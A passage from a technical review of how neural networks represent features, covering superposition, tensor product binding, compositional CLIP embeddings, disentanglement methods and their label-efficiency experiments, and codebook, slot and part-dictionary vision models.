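where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Storing more features lowers the first term, but any overlap between them raises the second, and it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as only one feature is present. A linear readout on a frozen embedding can put a threshold on its final score, but it cannot clean up the individual features before adding them together.

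The crowding is less severe in a real embedding than in two dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two randomly chosen directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

Superposition makes single units respond to unrelated things, because five directions cannot all lie along two axes. If feature 1 lies along the first unit, that unit also responds positively to features 2 and 5 and negatively to features 3 and 4. Elhage and colleagues call such units polysemantic. Turning the axes back gives each property in the rotated code its own unit, but no change of axes can do this for the pentagon. The toy networks show that superposition can occur, but not how much of it there is in a large vision model. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry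 over to real networks. They also say that some units in vision networks respond to one clear property, such as a curve.

Each of the pentagon's five directions still has a fixed meaning, even though neither unit does, but people need not understand that meaning. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure, new to science, that the network AlphaFold might discover while learning to predict protein shapes. A new task could use such a direction if there were a way to find it. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, are one attempt to find such directions.

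The amount of interference may also depend on the task. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The network learned nearly perpendicular directions for the features within each set, so most of the overlap was between the sets. If large vision models do the same, the features of buildings might interfere little with a task that involves only animals.

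### Binding parts to positions

Even a perfect list of the features present does not describe how they are arranged. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn centred a challenge to neural networks on this kind of structure. Anyone who understands "cats chase dogs" can also understand "dogs chase cats", because the two sentences have the same parts in different positions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Fodor and Pylyshyn the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one internally. Adding word vectors would not be enough, since the sum is the same in any order.

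Paul Smolensky replied with tensor product representations, which he set out in full in 1990. In this scheme, a structure is a set of fillers, such as "cats", each paired with a role, such as "subject". Each filler and role has its own vector. Multiplying each entry of a filler's vector by each entry of its role's vector binds the two and gives a grid of numbers. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives the code for the whole structure.

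Take an image with one coloured shape on the left and another on the right. Let red be (2, 1) and blue be (1, 3), and let the roles be left (1, 1) and right (1, −1). With red on the left and blue on the right, the code is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

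| Scene | Sum of the colour vectors | Tensor product code |
|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | 3, 4 | 3, 1, 4, −2 |
| Blue left, red right | 3, 4 | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

The average of the two numbers in each row of the grid gives the colour on the left, which is (2, 1), or red, for the first scene and (1, 3), or blue, for the second. Half the difference between the numbers in each row gives the colour on the right. This step, called unbinding, recovers every filler exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

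None of the four numbers stands for anything alone, but the parts are reusable. Unbinding only takes weighted sums, so a linear readout can do it. A rule that recognises red on the left will also work on the right if the unbinding weights for "left" are replaced with those for "right". The drawback is size, because the code's length is the length of a filler vector times the length of a role vector. With ten independent roles and fillers of 100 numbers each, the code needs 1,000 numbers.

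McCoy and colleagues point out that people can directly read a code built from very simple role and filler vectors, though rotating the code makes it hard to read.

### Tensor products in trained networks

*Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song, 2024) builds a vision network around this idea. Its roles are factors such as floor colour, and its fillers are values such as magenta. The network turns an image into a vector, unbinds a filler for each role, and replaces each filler with the nearest entry in a learned list. It then builds an exact tensor product from these entries and reconstructs the image from it. Training penalises the distance between the original vector and the exact product but lets the vector deviate a little, so the vector is called a "soft" tensor product.

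The components are partly labelled. The training images come in pairs that differ in one factor, and the network receives the identity of that factor but not its values.

Sun and colleagues compared their network with seven others that keep each factor in its own number or block of numbers. They scored the networks on a standard measure of how closely each part of a code corresponds to one factor, where 1 is best. Their network scored 0.863 on images of cars, against 0.664 for the best alternative, and 0.828 against 0.475 on MPI3D, a harder set showing objects on a robot arm. On 3D Shapes it scored slightly lower than the best alternative, 0.926 against 0.963.

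With only 100 labelled MPI3D images, a predictor trained on the soft code also explained 49% of the variation in the factors, compared with 21% for the best alternative. The alternatives had separated the MPI3D factors poorly, so this result shows that the network learned a better code than they did, not that mixing a good code improves it. It therefore does not contradict the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, in which a perfect property code needed fewer examples than the same code mixed by rotation.

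Sun and colleagues suggest that distributed codes might be easier to learn and use because they make training smoother, use the available dimensions more fully, and tolerate noise in single units. They tested the effect of distribution more directly by making the tensor products sparser. The MPI3D score fell from 0.828 to 0.704, though the sparser version's results varied a lot between training runs. Forcing the vectors to be almost exact tensor products lowered the score further, to 0.598.

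Networks may also develop such structure without being designed to. McCoy and colleagues tested for this with a method called DISCOVER. The experimenter proposes a set of roles, such as positions in a list. DISCOVER then learns filler and role vectors whose tensor products, after a linear transformation, best approximate the network's internal vectors. The experimenter replaces the original vectors with these approximations and checks whether the network still gives the right output.

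In networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the approximation worked on at least 99.98% of test lists in all ten training runs when each role gave a letter's position from both ends. It did poorly when every letter had the same role. McCoy and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Replacing the model's vectors for the input with approximations lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

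They also edited the vectors. They subtracted "polite" bound to one role and added it bound to another, which made the model treat "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90%.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the networks combine roles with fillers or store a separate vector for each pair. They withheld some pairs when fitting DISCOVER, such as the letter C in third place. For almost all the networks, DISCOVER still predicted vectors for the withheld pairs much better than chance.

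All these tests used lists of letters or text, not images. The method also needs someone to propose the roles, which is easier for a sentence than for a photograph. A network with compositional vectors can still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may develop such vectors only for combinations that appeared in training.

In their view, networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly, so they do not conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn were right. One piece of evidence comes from decoders trained to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's internal vector for the full stop at its end. On complex sentences, the decoder for the model's middle layer was right 71% of the time with the real vectors and 96% with DISCOVER's cleaner approximations. The decoder had apparently learned to rely on a tensor product structure that the real vectors contain only imperfectly.

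### Adding attributes and objects

For vision models, there is evidence of a simpler structure without roles. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions, with one network for each, so that matching pairs get similar vectors. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, asked whether CLIP's vector for a caption such as "a red bike" is close to a sum:

$$u_{\text{red bike}} \approx u_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{bike}}.$$

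Here $u_0$ is the average vector of all the captions considered, and $u_{\text{red}}$ is the average vector of captions with "red", minus $u_0$. Trager and colleagues call such vectors "ideal words". They proved that the sum is exact only if the model treats colour and object as independent given the image. This is because the log-probability CLIP assigns to a caption depends linearly on the caption's vector, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities.

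MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object, provides one test of the approximation. It has 28,175 possible pairs, which the approximation builds from only 360 ideal words. Ideal words identified the correct pair for 11.5% of images, compared with 7.7% with a separate caption vector for every pair. On a set of shoe photographs, ideal words did slightly worse than separate captions, at 10.8% against 12.4%. The approximation thus loses little, though accuracy is low in every case.

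Some phrases do not decompose into the meanings of their words. When an image generator receives CLIP's vector for "a photo of a green house", the other meaning, a greenhouse, influences the image. When it receives the sum of ideal words instead, it produces houses that are green, because averaging over many objects leaves only the colour in $u_{\text{green}}$. The ideal word therefore keeps one meaning and loses the original vector's dependence on context.

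These experiments mostly break down caption vectors, but one also used image vectors. The task was to find photographs of a particular item of clothing from a description such as "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch", given five example images of the item. Trager and colleagues took the caption vector for an ordinary shirt and added the difference between the average image vector of the particular shirt and that of shirts in general. Without any training, this scored 37.0 on a ranking measure, compared with 28.4 for a method that trains a new word for each item. The difference vector worked in captions about many settings, although it is spread over many units and stands for something that has no name.

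Later work allows for curved spaces. CLIP's vectors are usually scaled to length 1, so they lie on a sphere, but the sum of two of them generally does not. A method called Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings flattens the sphere around the average vector, as a map flattens the area around a city. It adds the attribute and object vectors there and projects the result back onto the sphere.

Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, extended this to other models, including DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In every model they studied, they found attribute and object vectors that help to recognise unseen combinations, so this kind of structure does not require training on captions. But they located the vectors by averaging over images with known attributes and objects. The results therefore show that named properties have stable directions in these embeddings,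 but do not show that those directions could be found without labels.

Vaish and colleagues also found that they didn't need to build a vector for each pair. Their score for "sliced banana" is the image's similarity to "sliced" plus its similarity to "banana". Because the two are added, the highest-scoring pair always combines the highest-scoring attribute and the highest-scoring object, each chosen separately. This is enough for a photograph with one labelled object, but it could not distinguish a sliced banana beside a whole loaf from a whole banana beside a sliced loaf.

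### Several objects in one vector

The binding problem is the difficulty of keeping track of which properties belong to which object. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear. A code that records only the presence of red, green, apple and pear would be the same for a green apple and a red pear.

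Disentangling the properties does not help distinguish a scene with a red circle and a blue square from one with a red square and a blue circle. In the property code, a red circle is (+1, +1) and a blue square is (−1, −1), so they add up to (0, 0). A red square and a blue circle also add up to (0, 0), and both sums stay the same if the code is rotated. The combination code has the least capacity of the three, but it is the only one that distinguishes the two scenes, which it represents as 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0.

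This is worse for reuse than a rotation because the information is missing. No readout of the summed code can learn to detect a red circle in such scenes, however many labels it is trained on.

Real vision networks have non-linear layers, so they can do more than add up the vectors of objects. They can form features for combinations such as "red circle", and these features can remain after the network averages its patch vectors. Superposition lets the network store many rare combinations in fewer dimensions. But the network would have to learn each combination separately, and one that never occurred in training might have no feature.

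Greff and colleagues argue that neural networks generalise less well than people because they lack a flexible way to bind properties together. The DISCOVER results count against the broadest version of this claim, since language models do seem to bind words to roles. The evidence for vision is less encouraging. Vaish and colleagues cite earlier findings that models such as CLIP often treat a caption as a "bag of words", ignoring how the words are arranged. Tensor products could in principle keep objects apart within a single vector, but vision models more commonly give each object a separate vector, called a slot, so that the properties of different objects are never added together.

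## Experiments on images whose factors are known

Lachapelle and colleagues showed that a disentangled code can reduce the number of labels a task needs, but their main simulation supplied a perfect code and used no images. A harder test is to have networks learn codes from unlabeled images, then check whether new tasks need fewer examples when the code is better disentangled. This requires images whose true factors are known, which researchers usually generate with a computer program.

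### Images drawn from a list of settings

Each image in dSprites, one of the most common test sets, shows a single white shape on a black background. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists its factors: three kinds of shape, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. The set has one image for every combination, or 737,280 in total. 3D Shapes has 480,000 images, one for each combination of its six factors. MPI3D has seven factors and about a million images of a robot arm, with rendered versions and a version of real photographs taken under controlled conditions.

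Because the program's settings are the true factors, an experimenter can change one factor, hold the others fixed and see which components change. The settings also provide labels, without hand labelling, for any task that depends on them. In the experiments below, the networks usually learn from the images alone, and the experimenters use the recorded factors only afterwards, to score the codes and train readouts.

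### The beta-VAE

Most of the early methods are versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a mean and a variance for each of a few units, often ten. The decoder receives a random draw $z$ from the normal distributions with those means and variances, and tries to reproduce the image. The beta-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains both networks to maximise

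$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right),$$

averaged over the training images. The first term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term penalises the encoder's distribution for this image, $q(z \mid x)$, for differing from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, in which every unit is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For a unit with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is

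$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A unit that ignores the image has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image and incurs no penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the objective is that of an ordinary VAE, and a unit with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 incurs a penalty of 3.8. With $\beta = 4$, the same unit's penalty is 15.2, so it must improve the reconstruction much more to lower the total loss.

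Chen and colleagues explained why the beta-VAE's heavier penalty might disentangle the factors. They split the average penalty into three parts: the information that the units carry about which image they came from, the statistical dependence between the units (total correlation), and how far each unit's overall distribution is from the fixed one. They argued that penalizing total correlation is what encourages disentanglement, and built a variant, the beta-TCVAE, that raises the weight on that part alone. In their tests, a high $\beta$ made the ordinary beta-VAE lose too much information about the images, while the variant's disentanglement score kept improving.

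### The mutual information gap

That score was the mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues also introduced. The mutual information $I(z_j; v_k)$ is the number of bits by which knowing unit $z_j$ reduces uncertainty about factor $v_k$, and the entropy $H(v_k)$ is the uncertainty to begin with. For each of the $K$ factors, one finds the unit with the most information about it, $z_{(1)}$, and the runner-up, $z_{(2)}$. The score is the average gap between them:

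$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{(1)}; v_k) - I(z_{(2)}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

Suppose the four images of the toy world are equally common, so that colour and shape each have an entropy of one bit.

| Code | Bits about colour in each unit | Bits about shape in each unit | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property code | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Rotated code | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour unit twice, shape unit once | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |

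In the rotated code, each unit reveals the colour for only half the images, and likewise the shape, so there is no gap.

The last code gets only half the maximum score, although every unit has a fixed meaning, because MIG also penalises duplicate units. Two other common scores don't penalise duplicates and are closer to a test of fixed meaning. For the FactorVAE score, an experimenter draws a batch of images that share the value of one factor, finds the unit that varies least, and checks how well that unit predicts which factor was constant. DCI disentanglement measures whether each unit is important for predicting only one factor.

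### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the components

If the four images are equally common, colour and shape are statistically independent. Colour is also independent of "match", a property that is +1 for red circles and blue squares and −1 for the other two images. Colour and match together identify every image, just as colour and shape do, so the frequencies of the images give no reason to prefer a shape unit over a match unit.

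Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent, continuous factors $z$, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$ but make every entry of $f(z)$ depend on every entry of $z$. A program that drew images from $f(z)$, by first undoing $f$, would produce the same images equally often as a program that drew them from $z$. A learning method that has only the images cannot distinguish the two programs, so its code must be entangled with respect to at least one of $z$ and $f(z)$.

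The proof constructs $f$ from a rotation. If hue and size are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, $f$ first converts each value to the point with the same rank in a standard normal distribution. It then rotates the resulting pair by 45 degrees. Two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud, so the rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Finally, $f$ converts both values back to the range from 0 to 1. An image with hue 0.8 and size 0.3 gets the coordinates 0.59 and 0.17. Changing only its size to 0.5 changes both coordinates, to 0.72 and 0.28. Across all images, however, the new coordinates are still independent and uniformly distributed, as hue and size were.

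More images would not help, since the two descriptions agree however many there are. Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that learning such codes is hopeless in practice. Some descriptions may be easier for a network to learn than others, and those may happen to be the true ones. The theorem means that success depends on whether this built-in preference, or inductive bias, suits the images.

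### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well existing preferences worked by training models with six methods, including the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, on seven data sets. They used six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting, which produced more than 12,000 models. All the models had ten units and the same network architecture.

The random seed affected disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in scores, the method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A model with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a poor seed and a good setting.

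Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, also did not reliably identify the good models. Locatello and colleagues tried choosing settings by their score on one data set and using them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a random one 59.3% of the time when judged by the same score, and 54.9% of the time when judged by a different one.

Locatello and colleagues then tested reuse by predicting the value of each factor from the frozen code, using either logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They trained these readouts on 10 to 10,000 labelled images and measured sample efficiency as the accuracy with 100 labels divided by the accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio. On dSprites and its variants, most disentanglement scores rose with accuracy, but the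 researchers could not say whether disentanglement was the cause, because some of the scores may also reflect how much information a code contains. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), added the robot-arm photographs of MPI3D, for more than 14,000 models in total, and reached the same conclusion.

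The result counts against the idea that these methods save labels. It is weaker evidence about disentanglement, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, because few of the models were well disentangled. The ratio also ignores overall accuracy. A code that allows 45% accuracy with 100 labels and 50% with 10,000 scores 0.9, while a far better code that goes from 70% to 95% scores 0.74.

### Puzzles that compare several images

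*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reported a more favourable result on a harder task. The task used puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing image from six candidates. In every row, one to three factors, such as wall colour and object size, stay constant and the rest vary. The wrong candidates are copies of the right one, altered to break this pattern.

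The experiment used 360 encoders, trained on versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes with four families of methods. Ten relation networks were then trained on each encoder's frozen codes, 3,600 in total. A relation network applies the same small network to every pair of images in the grid, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a score for the candidate.

Early in training, the relation networks were more accurate with more disentangled codes, and the FactorVAE score was a good predictor of accuracy, much better than reconstruction error. Networks that received the true factors instead of a learned code also did well after only a few steps. After 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. With enough training, the information in a code mattered more than how it was arranged, so less disentangled codes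 were still reusable, though networks took longer to learn to use them.

MIG predicted early accuracy only weakly. The scores that predicted it best mostly measure whether each unit tracks a single factor, and they do not penalize several units for tracking the same factor. This suggests that units with a fixed meaning helped more on the puzzles than having exactly one unit per factor.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues saw the clearest benefit in the first 20,000 training steps. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so even this early phase involved 640,000 puzzles. The experiment shows faster learning on a demanding task, but not that a readout can learn from a few dozen labels.

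### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks differ in how much they depend on the arrangement of the code. Predicting one factor from one image requires a single rule, and if the code mixes the factors linearly, that rule is a different weighted sum. In a puzzle, the network has to identify which factors stay constant along a row. With the property code, a constant colour shows up as one unit that does not change. With the rotated code, both units can change from image to image while the colour stays the same, and only the difference $u - v$ remains constant, so the relation network has to find that difference before it can solve the puzzle.

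The readout also matters, because the theory predicts a benefit for readouts that favour sparse rules when labels are few compared with the number of units. The first study used logistic regression from a standard software package whose default is an L2 penalty, and undoing a rotation does not help a readout with that penalty. The study also had only ten units, so even 100 labels meant ten examples per unit, whereas the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues had 100 units and as few as 25 examples.

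This explanation does not cover the boosted trees. A decision tree splits the data on one unit at a time, so mixing the factors should make them harder for it to predict, yet Locatello and colleagues found no reliable gain in efficiency with trees either. The scarcity of well-disentangled models and the blind spot of the ratio may explain this, but their experiment cannot confirm it. Neither study compared codes with identical content, as a rotation experiment does, so the differences in accuracy may have come from the information in the codes rather than its arrangement.

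### Learning from pairs of images

The problem is much easier when the images come in pairs that share some factors, as neighbouring video frames do. Going from a red circle to a red square changes one unit of the property code but both units of the rotated code. If most pairs differ in only a few factors, favouring codes in which few units change can therefore identify the property code.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, studied pairs of images in which only some factors change. They proved that any model that reproduces the distribution of these pairs has one unit per factor, up to reordering and a distortion of each unit's scale. The proof assumes unlimited data, a known number of changed factors and certain technical conditions. Their practical method does not need to know how many factors changed. It measures how much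 each unit differs between the two images, treats the units with small differences as shared, and gives both images the average value for those units. Nobody has to name the factors or mark which ones changed, so the resulting components are unlabelled.

They trained 6,000 models on image pairs from five data sets, some with this method and others with older versions that require knowing which factors each pair shares. The models trained without that information were clearly more disentangled than 9,000 models trained on single images. They could also identify the better models by their training loss on the pairs, so choosing a model required no labels.

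When Locatello and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiment on 3D Shapes with these codes, models with a lower loss again led to better performance, but only at low sample sizes. So neither the early advantage nor its disappearance with more samples depended on the unreliable methods of 2019.

### Unseen combinations of known properties

Reuse can also mean handling familiar properties in new combinations. If a shape component has a fixed meaning, a shape readout trained only on red objects should work on blue ones. The paired-image study tested this by training a readout on 10,000 labels with one factor held constant, then testing it on images where that factor had other values. Locatello and colleagues found that more disentangled codes tended to do better on this test, although accuracy was lower than on ordinary test images. However, the combinations were new only to the readout, because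 the encoder had already seen every colour with every shape.

Generalising to a new combination of factors is harder if the encoder has never seen that combination either. Montero and colleagues studied this case in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) and *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). They showed that greater disentanglement does not necessarily improve performance on new combinations, according to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025). Schott and colleagues (2022) found similarly that many design features meant to help networks trained with labels were not sufficient.

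Camposampiero and colleagues attribute part of the variation between such studies to how much the test images differ from the training images. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and a test image shows a small blue cube. In an easy test, only this combination of three values is new, and the training images included small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects. A network that mixes size and shape can still pass, because it was trained on small cubes. In a hard test, even pairs of values are new, so the training images may have included no blue cubes of any size. The researchers trained more than 5,000 vision models on six data sets, with labels for every factor. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most models were almost perfect on the easy tests but did poorly on the hard ones. No model handled factor values that were missing from its training images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet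 generally did worse than those trained from scratch.

Giving each factor its own network helped most. Camposampiero and colleagues also designed a version that needs fewer resources, in which each factor has its own first layer and the remaining layers are shared. For test images with new combinations, the table shows the percentage on which each design got every factor right. I-RAVEN consists of simple puzzle panels and CLEVR of rendered scenes with geometric solids.

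| Design | Extra weights | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | None | 41.6 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Separate first layers | 6 to 16% | 54.0 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| Separate networks | 300 to 600% | 70.8 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 |

Separating the factors therefore helps with new combinations when the separation is built into the network. But these networks were given a label for every factor, so what each component represents was decided in advance. The ordinary networks had the same labels, so knowing the factors is not enough. A component can track shape on every combination in the training data and fail to do so on a new one. It then represents shape reliably only within the range where someone has checked it, and a good disentanglement score on familiar combinations does not show that it fails elsewhere.

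### Better methods and the 2026 result

Methods for learning disentangled codes have improved greatly since 2019. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) reports a DCI disentanglement score of 0.977 on 3D Shapes for its new method, compared with 0.611 for FactorVAE, a method from 2018. On the rendered version of MPI3D, the scores are 0.710 for the new method and 0.240 for FactorVAE.

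The new method learns to move random noise, step by step, until it becomes a compressed version of the image. The direction of movement is called the velocity. An encoder describes the image with 20 numbers, and a small network expands each number into a short vector, called a token, that guides the movement. At every location in the compressed image, the method divides the velocity among the tokens, and training penalises tokens whose shares overlap. This penalty is the kind of built-in preference that is necessary according to the impossibility theorem. Removing it lowered the disentanglement score on all three test sets.

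Chi and colleagues then repeated the label-efficiency test with boosted trees. For each method, the table gives the accuracy with 100 labels as a percentage of the accuracy with 10,000, along with the DCI disentanglement. The four competing methods all generate images by removing noise in many steps.

| Method | Disentanglement, 3D Shapes | Accuracy kept, 3D Shapes | Disentanglement, MPI3D | Accuracy kept, MPI3D |
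|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 73.2% | 0.337 | 70.0% |
| FDAE | 0.917 | 74.6% | 0.528 | 74.5% |
| DyGA | 0.938 | 86.3% | 0.627 | 75.7% |
| EncDiff | 0.969 | 77.2% | 0.685 | 70.1% |
| Flow matching | 0.977 | 89.0% | 0.710 | 75.9% |

On 3D Shapes, flow matching kept 89.0% of its accuracy, compared with 86.3% for the next-best method. On MPI3D, its lead over DyGA was too small to be meaningful. More disentangled codes mostly kept more accuracy, but EncDiff was a clear exception on both datasets. With 1,000 labels, every method kept at least 92.8% on 3D Shapes, so the differences were again largest when labels were scarce.

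This is more encouraging than the 2019 result, and it fits the theory, since boosted trees can exploit a code with separate factors. But the measure is still a ratio, which doesn't show how accurate each method was to begin with. All five methods also aim at disentanglement, so the comparison doesn't show how an ordinary distributed embedding, such as that of DINOv2, would have done with the same 100 labels.

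### From rendered scenes to photographs

Test sets such as dSprites contain every combination of factors equally often, but photographs do not. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of body height and foot length, which mostly go together even though people can imagine them varying separately. They trained 4,260 models, many on test sets in which they had made two factors correlate. When object size and orientation in 3D Shapes were strongly correlated, even the most disentangled of 180 models mixed them. It had learned a version of the rotated code, in which one unit encoded the direction along which both factors increased together and another encoded the direction perpendicular to it.

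Träuble and colleagues proved that the training objective favours codes that mix correlated factors. A VAE treats its units as independent, so with one unit for height and another for foot length, it would generate tall people with tiny feet too often. A code that mixes the two can match the data better. A few labels were enough to separate the factors afterwards, and training on pairs of images also helped.

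*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (June 2026) presents a theory that relies on a different condition. Under this theory, unlabelled factors can be recovered if each one changes the image in a direction at right angles to the others and if every combination of values is possible. The factors need not be independent, though independent factors with a limited range always meet the second requirement. But the physical world rules out some combinations. For example, in a test set described in the dissertation *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a robot finger cannot pass through a cube.

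Photographs usually have no complete list of factors against which to score a code. The face collection CelebA has labels for its attributes, but the dissertation notes that they are only qualitative and give no fine control over the factors. Chi and colleagues report a high score on CelebA for how well single components match the labelled attributes, but such a score cannot cover unlabelled properties. Their method also needs the number of components in advance, which nobody knows for a photograph collection. With only five components for the six factors of 3D Shapes, its disentanglement fell from 0.977 to 0.710. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also assumes that the factors are known, and acknowledges as a limitation that real ones may be unknown or far more complex.

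The tasks are also unusually favourable to disentangled codes. In the label-efficiency tests, the readout predicts the same factors that define a disentangled code, so each task needs only one of them. A doctor's question about a photograph of a mole may instead depend on many properties, or on a combination that no component matches.

The people who made these test sets chose factors they could name, such as wall colour and object size, so a component that tracks one of them is also easy to interpret. However, none of the readouts used the names.

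## Vision systems built from unlabelled, symbol-like parts

A beta-VAE describes every image with values for the same few variables. That suits a picture of one shape, but handwritten characters have different numbers of strokes, and many share the same stroke. Some researchers have therefore designed vision networks whose components are parts, meaning pieces that recur across images and can be recombined. The networks are trained without predefined names for these parts.

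These systems come closer than most vision networks to a symbol-like code, so they are useful for testing whether such a code makes reuse easier. A convincing experiment would use the parts on a new task and compare them with a dense embedding (an ordinary distributed vector without separate parts) from a similarly trained network. To show that interpretability matters, the experiment would also need to compare parts that people understand with parts that recur just as reliably but that nobody can interpret.

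### Codebooks

The usual way to turn a vector into a symbol is vector quantisation. A codebook is a learned list of vectors, $e_1$ to $e_K$. The network compares the vector $z$ for an image region with every entry and keeps only the number of the closest one:

$$s = \arg\min_k \lVert z - e_k \rVert.$$

Suppose the codebook entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a region has the vector (0.9, 0.2). Its distances from the three entries are 0.22, 1.20 and 1.91. The first entry is nearest, so the region becomes symbol 1. A region with the vector (0.8, −0.1) is also nearest to the first entry, again at a distance of 0.22, and gets the same symbol. A readout that receives only the symbol cannot distinguish the two regions.

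Training adjusts a codebook's entries to represent the data as well as possible. *CtD* (2026) applies this to a system in which one network describes images to another. The system first learns a codebook for single concepts, then reuses its entries in longer phrases. In one data set, 50 concepts combine into about 25,000 training phrases of five concepts each.

A symbol from an eight-entry codebook carries at most three bits, so designers often keep extra detail. *Discrete JEPA* (2025) quantises only the vectors that summarise an image's content and leaves the vectors for individual patches continuous. *DisParQ* (2026) adds a codebook to a large frozen vision model and assigns each patch to exactly one part, such as a wheel. A second discrete code records the part's appearance, such as the type of wheel. A decoder then has to rebuild the frozen model's representation from these codes alone,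 which tests how much information they preserve.

A codebook entry has a fixed meaning if the regions assigned to it share a property. Like a tensor product code, a codebook can be both symbol-like and distributed, because each entry is a distributed vector. In *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024) bind each factor, such as colour, to its value, such as red, using circular convolution. Unlike a tensor product, this operation gives a vector no longer than the originals. To recolour an object, their system replaces one value vector with another and regenerates the image. The method needs more than unlabelled images, because it trains on pairs of images that differ in one property.

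### Slots for separate objects

A codebook entry identifies what a region looks like but not which object it belongs to. Slots address the second question, which is part of the binding problem. In the most common method, slot attention, the network starts with a few slot vectors and measures how similar each one is to each region of the image. It converts each region's similarities into shares that add up to 1. For example, if there are two slots and a region scores 2 with one and 0 with the other, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The network then updates each slot using an average of the regions, weighted by that slot's shares. After a few rounds, each slot usually represents one object or part.

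A readout can then apply one rule for red circles to every slot. But a slot has no fixed meaning, because the first slot may hold a circle in one image and a square in the next. Any components with a fixed meaning are inside the slots, such as a direction that tracks colour whichever object a slot holds.

### Learning a dictionary of parts

Cheng and Chin's Transitional Dictionary Learning (TDL) learns to cut images into parts while building a dictionary of those parts. Several copies of one network, with shared weights, work on an image in parallel. Each copy proposes a part by producing a mask, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The masks start random, and the copies revise them over several rounds. In each round, a copy receives the image, its own mask and the sum of the other copies' masks.

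Training minimises a loss with four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \alpha_1 L_{\text{overlap}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{resources}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{norm}}.$$

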